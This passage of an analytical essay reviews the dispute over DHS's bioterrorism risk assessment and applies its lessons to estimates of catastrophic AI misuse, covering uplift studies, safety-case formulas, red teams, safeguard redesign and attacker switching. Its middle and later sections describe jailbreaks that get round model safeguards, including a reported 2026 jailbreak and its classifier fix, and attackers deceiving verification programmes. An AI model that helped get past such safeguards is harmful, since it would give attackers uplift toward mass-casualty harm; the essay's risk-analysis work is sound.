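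If the defender doesn't know which case applies, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. That defence is splitting, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, while guarding B could leave as many as 342,000.

The example also shows how the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula can mislead. An attacker who goes ahead with B only after learning that it will work succeeds every time. An analyst who multiplies the 0.6 chance of attack by the original 0.6 chance of success gets 360,000 expected deaths from an unguarded B, but the correct figure is 600,000.

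However, 0.4 and 0.6 are themselves attack probabilities, and the defender can work them out by knowing that the attacker can do the research, without knowing what it will show. Ezell made a similar argument in a letter to the journal, saying that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't do so when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

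They pointed to another of their invented cases. Past records show that 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But the attackers know that they have elite and ordinary members, and that both do better with B:

| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
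| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks easier only because the elite members nearly always chose it. If the new defences push attackers towards B, the success rate in each group roughly doubles.

This is a real danger, but it isn't specific to expert probabilities. Brown's optimisation would also go wrong if someone gave it damage estimates based on the pooled success rates. The case supports testing several assumptions about what attackers know more than it supports any one of the models.

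Ezell also disagreed with Brown and Cox about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, in which, by their account, experts did slightly worse than chance on events of this kind. Ezell pointed to a conflict-warning programme at the Pentagon's research agency that required 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation of the programme that Brown and Cox quoted, crude models could nearly reach that target by relying mostly on past events. A model that used only past events would miss every new conflict, so the 80% requirement is poor evidence that anyone can predict a new kind of attack. Tetlock's results are more relevant, though they concern political experts in general, not analysts who follow particular terrorist groups.

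### Deriving the probabilities

In 2009, David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and Banks, the committee member, described a method called adversarial risk analysis. Like the committee's models, it treats the attacker as someone pursuing a goal, but like the BTRA, it produces a probability for each attack. Rios and Rios Insua (2012) applied the method to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. They objected that standard game theory assumes both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least agree on how likely the possible ones are, even though terrorists try to hide theirs.

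In one of their examples, the US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It thinks a hijacking attempt would succeed with probability 0.1 with marshals and 0.8 without them. On the government's scale for valuing outcomes, marshals make it better off by 44 points if terrorists attempt a hijacking and worse off by 20 if they don't. Marshals are therefore worth having if the probability of an attempt is above 20/64, or about 31%.

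To estimate that probability, the analyst sets ranges for how much the terrorists value success and staying at home, how likely they think success is, and how likely they think it is that marshals will be present. The computer draws one value from each range and calculates whether a terrorist with those views would attempt an attack. In one draw, success might be worth 90 and staying at home 20, with a 20% chance of success against marshals and 70% without. If the terrorist considers marshals as likely as not, the overall chance of success is 45%. An attempt is then worth 90 × 0.45 = 40.5, which is more than 20, so the terrorist tries. After thousands of draws, the attack probability is the share in which the terrorist tries.

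This addresses DHS's main objection, because the draws use the attacker's beliefs about success, even if they are wrong. But the ranges still come from experts. The reasoning can also continue indefinitely, since what the terrorist expects of the government depends on what the terrorist thinks the government expects. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the information runs out, use a distribution that assumes as little as possible, and check whether the recommendation depends on it.

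When the analyst has little information, the estimated probability of an attack depends more on the method than on the attacker. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) illustrates this with an adversary who acts if one uncertain quantity is larger than another. If the analyst's best guess is that the first quantity is larger by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the adversary acts is 98%. If the standard deviation is 1, the probability is 58%, and it approaches 50% as uncertainty increases. For something as rare as a bioterrorist attack, 50% would be implausibly high, so the analyst also needs some evidence of how rarely anyone attempts one.

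### What DHS did next

Despite its dispute with the committee, DHS showed some interest in these methods. In its 2008 review, it said it had planned and budgeted for several decision analysis projects in fiscal year 2009, covering bioterrorism and other weapons of mass destruction. It is unclear whether these projects led DHS to include an adaptive adversary in the BTRA.

DHS kept using the BTRA after the 2008 critique. In 2010 the National Research Council reviewed risk analysis across DHS and urged the department to build its own staff of trained risk analysts. About a decade after the original critique, GAO found that the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a DHS laboratory, based its threat research largely on knowledge gaps identified through the BTRA process. Using the BTRA to decide what to study next is more modest than using it to rank agents by risk, and it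 depends less on accurate attack probabilities.

Neither side in this debate had tested its method against real attacks. Brown and Cox complained in 2011 that nobody had shown that PRA with expert judgments validly predicts terrorism risk. Brown and colleagues said more than a hundred studies at the Naval Postgraduate School had validated their own approach, but those studies looked for weak points in power grids and other infrastructure. Finding the worst possible attack on a power grid doesn't show that terrorists would choose it.

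## What does the dispute imply for estimates of catastrophic AI misuse?

Researchers who estimate the risk of catastrophic AI misuse mostly rely on judgment for how often people will attack, as DHS did. They put more work into estimating uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system, because laboratory trials and benchmark tests can measure at least part of it. Four estimates from 2025 show the results and limits of this approach.

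### The four estimates

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if leading AI models also had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

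Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calculated a similar figure from its components. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who release a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The arrows in the table show what changes if AI becomes good at coaching laboratory work and planning attacks.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
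|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million people who could succeed | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti also assumed that one release in five would cause an epidemic. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

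Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They calculated expected losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The chance of success is a product of the chances at successive steps, like a path through the BTRA's tree. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model answer as five invented experts. Expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 in seven scenarios. Where humans and the language model estimated the same scenario, the increase based on the humans' estimates could be more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

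Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, described how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen level. Their developer is hypothetical and their numbers are illustrative. The formula is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer pays a red team to get round the safeguards, measures how long this takes, and adds that time to the attackers' work.

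In a hypothetical example, half the attackers give up after three months and half after nine. With an AI assistant without safeguards, their chance of success is 2% after one month's work, 10% after three and 40% after nine, so the average is 25%. Without the assistant, the average is 4%. If safeguards make everything take three times as long, attackers get only as far in nine months as they would have in three, and only as far in three as they would have in one. The average falls to 6%, so the safeguards cut the assistant's uplift from 21 percentage points to 2.

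### Attack probability is still an input

All four estimates rely on people to supply the frequency of attacks, though not always as a separate number. The Forecasting Research Institute left each forecaster to include it in an overall judgment. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards don't change the number of attempts, so even an attacker who expects to fail still tries. Their model does calculate part of the attacker's behaviour, because better safeguards use up more of the time that attackers are willing to spend.

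Murray and colleagues let the number of attackers and attempts vary with the AI's benchmark scores. This avoids one fault of the BTRA, whose attack probabilities did not change with new discoveries. They did not ask how the numbers of attackers and attempts would change if defences improved.

Righetti cites the committee's report, Ezell and colleagues, and Brown and Cox from the earlier dispute, and concludes that modelers should keep models simple, add qualitative discussion and consult a representative range of experts. Righetti's model still takes the rate of attempts as an input, although Righetti points out that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work, and suggests that future models link the rate of attempts to the expected chance of success.

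That link could make a large difference. Multiplying the rounded inputs in the table gives 0.17% a year before the change in AI and 1.4% after it, which is close enough to Righetti's simulated results for a rough test. If the rate of attempts among people without biology PhDs did not double, the second figure would be 0.8%. So almost half of the increase comes from a judgment about how often people would try, and tests of an AI model's biological knowledge can't show whether that judgment is right.

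The survey comes closest to what von Winterfeldt and Ezell recommended, since the forecasters gave a new probability for each package of defences. They considered 13 levels of AI capability and a few packages, and the weakness of this approach is that anyone interested in a different package would have to ask them again.

### What attackers could use instead

Three of the estimates are for a world where AI in general has reached a certain level, so the attacker's choice of model hardly matters. Righetti assumes no new safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They also assume that defences don't improve, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

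A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its own safeguards achieve. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If analysts treated that probability as fixed for each model, they would repeat the BTRA's mistake, because an attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model. The 0.4% forecast avoids part of this problem by assuming that all leading models have closed weights, but it can't be used to estimate what one company's safeguards achieve when a rival publishes its weights.

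Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards make novices spend longer on their requests but don't change the requests or their order. This gives odd results when the safeguards are very good. If they made everything take nine times as long in the invented example, the average chance of success would drop to about 1%, well below the 4% for attackers with no assistant. Real attackers would stop using the assistant. A better model would give them the higher of their chances with and without the assistant, and count any other AI they could use as a further option.

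Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

In the example above, attackers have a 25% chance of success with the unguarded model and a 6% chance with the guarded one. Suppose they have a 12% chance with an open-weight model. All three numbers are invented and do not describe Anthropic's models. For simplicity, Mythos counts as unguarded.

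| What attackers do once the safeguards are in place | Successes per 100 planned attacks | Successes the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the guarded model | 6 | 19 |
| Switch to the open-weight model | 12 | 13 |
| One in ten gets into Mythos, the rest switch | 13 | 12 |
| The same, but half of all attackers give up first | 7 | 18 |

An estimate with fixed probabilities gives the first row. It leaves out switching and the chance that an attacker deceives the verification programme or takes over an approved user's account, so it makes the safeguards look better than they are. Leaving out deterrence makes them look worse than they are, which in the last row nearly cancels the first two errors. Determining which effect is larger requires studying what attackers want and what else they could use.

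Switching also changes how much harm the release does. If Anthropic had released neither model, attackers in this example would still have succeeded 12 times in 100 with the open-weight model. In the third row, the release adds only about one more success. The safeguards prevent fewer attacks than the simple estimate suggests, but most of the remaining attacks would have happened without the release. A company that reports only the risk it adds could truthfully call that risk small while the total risk stays high.

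### What attackers know, and what an estimate tells them

A user of a public AI model can probe its safeguards directly, at the risk of losing an account, whereas a would-be bioterrorist in 2006 could learn about American defences only from outside. Clymer and colleagues handle this fairly well by using a red team that has at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice attacker would, can search for jailbreaks online and on black markets, and earns large sums for succeeding. They also expect the red team to be more skilled than the average novice.

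Clymer and colleagues are less cautious about what happens after someone finds a jailbreak that works on everything. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit after such a jailbreak appears, so a developer that can fix or withdraw its model within one month can act in time. But they assume that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers. If news of it prompts new attempts, the risk crosses the limit sooner. One month is also too slow for harms that an attacker can cause within days, which they leave as an open problem.

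An attacker can also test a safeguard before committing months to a plan, much as the attackers Brown and Cox describe research their options. Those who find a way through continue, and the others turn to something else. If the attackers who matter most are the ones who got through quickly, the average time a red team needs to get past the safeguard is a poor guide to them.

Publication matters more for AI misuse estimates than it did for the BTRA, whose results were classified. Righetti notes that media coverage might draw attention to epidemic terrorism and inspire imitators, but that COVID-19 did not appear to have this effect on al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

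*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the more specific finding that language models can enable people with little training in biology to perform at or above expert level. Its authors call this an "attention hazard" because it alerts people who might misuse the models that lack of training is no longer the barrier it was, but they published it so that governments and biosecurity specialists could prepare.

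That seems the right choice for most such work. An overall probability of 1% a year gives attackers almost nothing to act on. A ranking of the attacks that gain most from AI is more useful to them, and could go out of date once they respond to it. But Murray and colleagues found the largest gain in amateur phishing, and criminals could easily have discovered that without a report.

### Capability thresholds

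AI companies' safety frameworks have mostly avoided estimating the probability of an attack. In 2025, Murray and colleagues wrote that companies usually test whether a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability and, if it has, apply safeguards chosen in advance. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model as a precaution, before determining whether the model had reached the capability level that requires them.

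The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but can express these estimates in words, scores or numbers. They also agree to define their risk tiers by capability, and may add risk estimates to those tiers.

A threshold has the advantage that a company can find out whether its model helps novices in a laboratory without guessing how many novices want to start an epidemic. The committee had a similar reason for asking DHS to drop the frequency of attacks from the BTRA. But a threshold can't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether they are worth their cost, as Murray and colleagues object. Like the BTRA's normalised risk, it also leaves out the absolute size of the problem.

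Righetti's model is partly an attempt to fill this gap. It starts from two test results, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of graduates able to make influenza virus and a satisfactory score for attack planning, and converts them into about $100 billion of expected damage a year. Righetti notes that this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. The conversion helps show what a threshold implies, but it can't settle whether a company has set the threshold in the right place, because the probability ranges nearly a hundredfold.

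### Faster feedback and faster change

AI developers can see people trying to misuse their models and can change the safeguards at once. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its defences every 24 hours. This gives developers a large advantage over the BTRA's analysts, who had few attacks to learn from and produced a new edition every two years.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows both how quickly a developer can repair safeguards and the limits of such repairs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced an earlier pair of models on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A jailbreak then prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models had returned by 1 July, and that a new classifier, a program that screens for misuse, blocked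 the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique, and an attacker who reads about the repair will look for another.

The records are also hard to interpret. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic said they sometimes caught harmless requests, so a developer can't count every trigger as an attack. Developers also can't see people who evade detection or who run an open-weight model on their own computer. If better safeguards drive attackers elsewhere, the misuse a company records will fall even if total misuse doesn't.

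AI capabilities also change so quickly that an estimate based on the current model can be out of date before anyone has finished reviewing it. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. On Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used, the share of tasks that a leading model could solve rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

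Researchers can at least check some of the intermediate steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial testing whether language models help people with laboratory work. The tournament forecasters predicted more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts, which somewhat supports Brown and Cox's doubts about expert prediction. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak. They also thought the chance of such an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

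The trial can't test that last judgment, because it depends on how many people would use the skill to attack. Victims of cybercrime often keep quiet and failed attacks rarely become public, but cybercrime is common enough to provide some evidence about attackers, while catastrophic biological attacks provide almost none. Even for ricin, a poison people do try to use, public records suggest about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.
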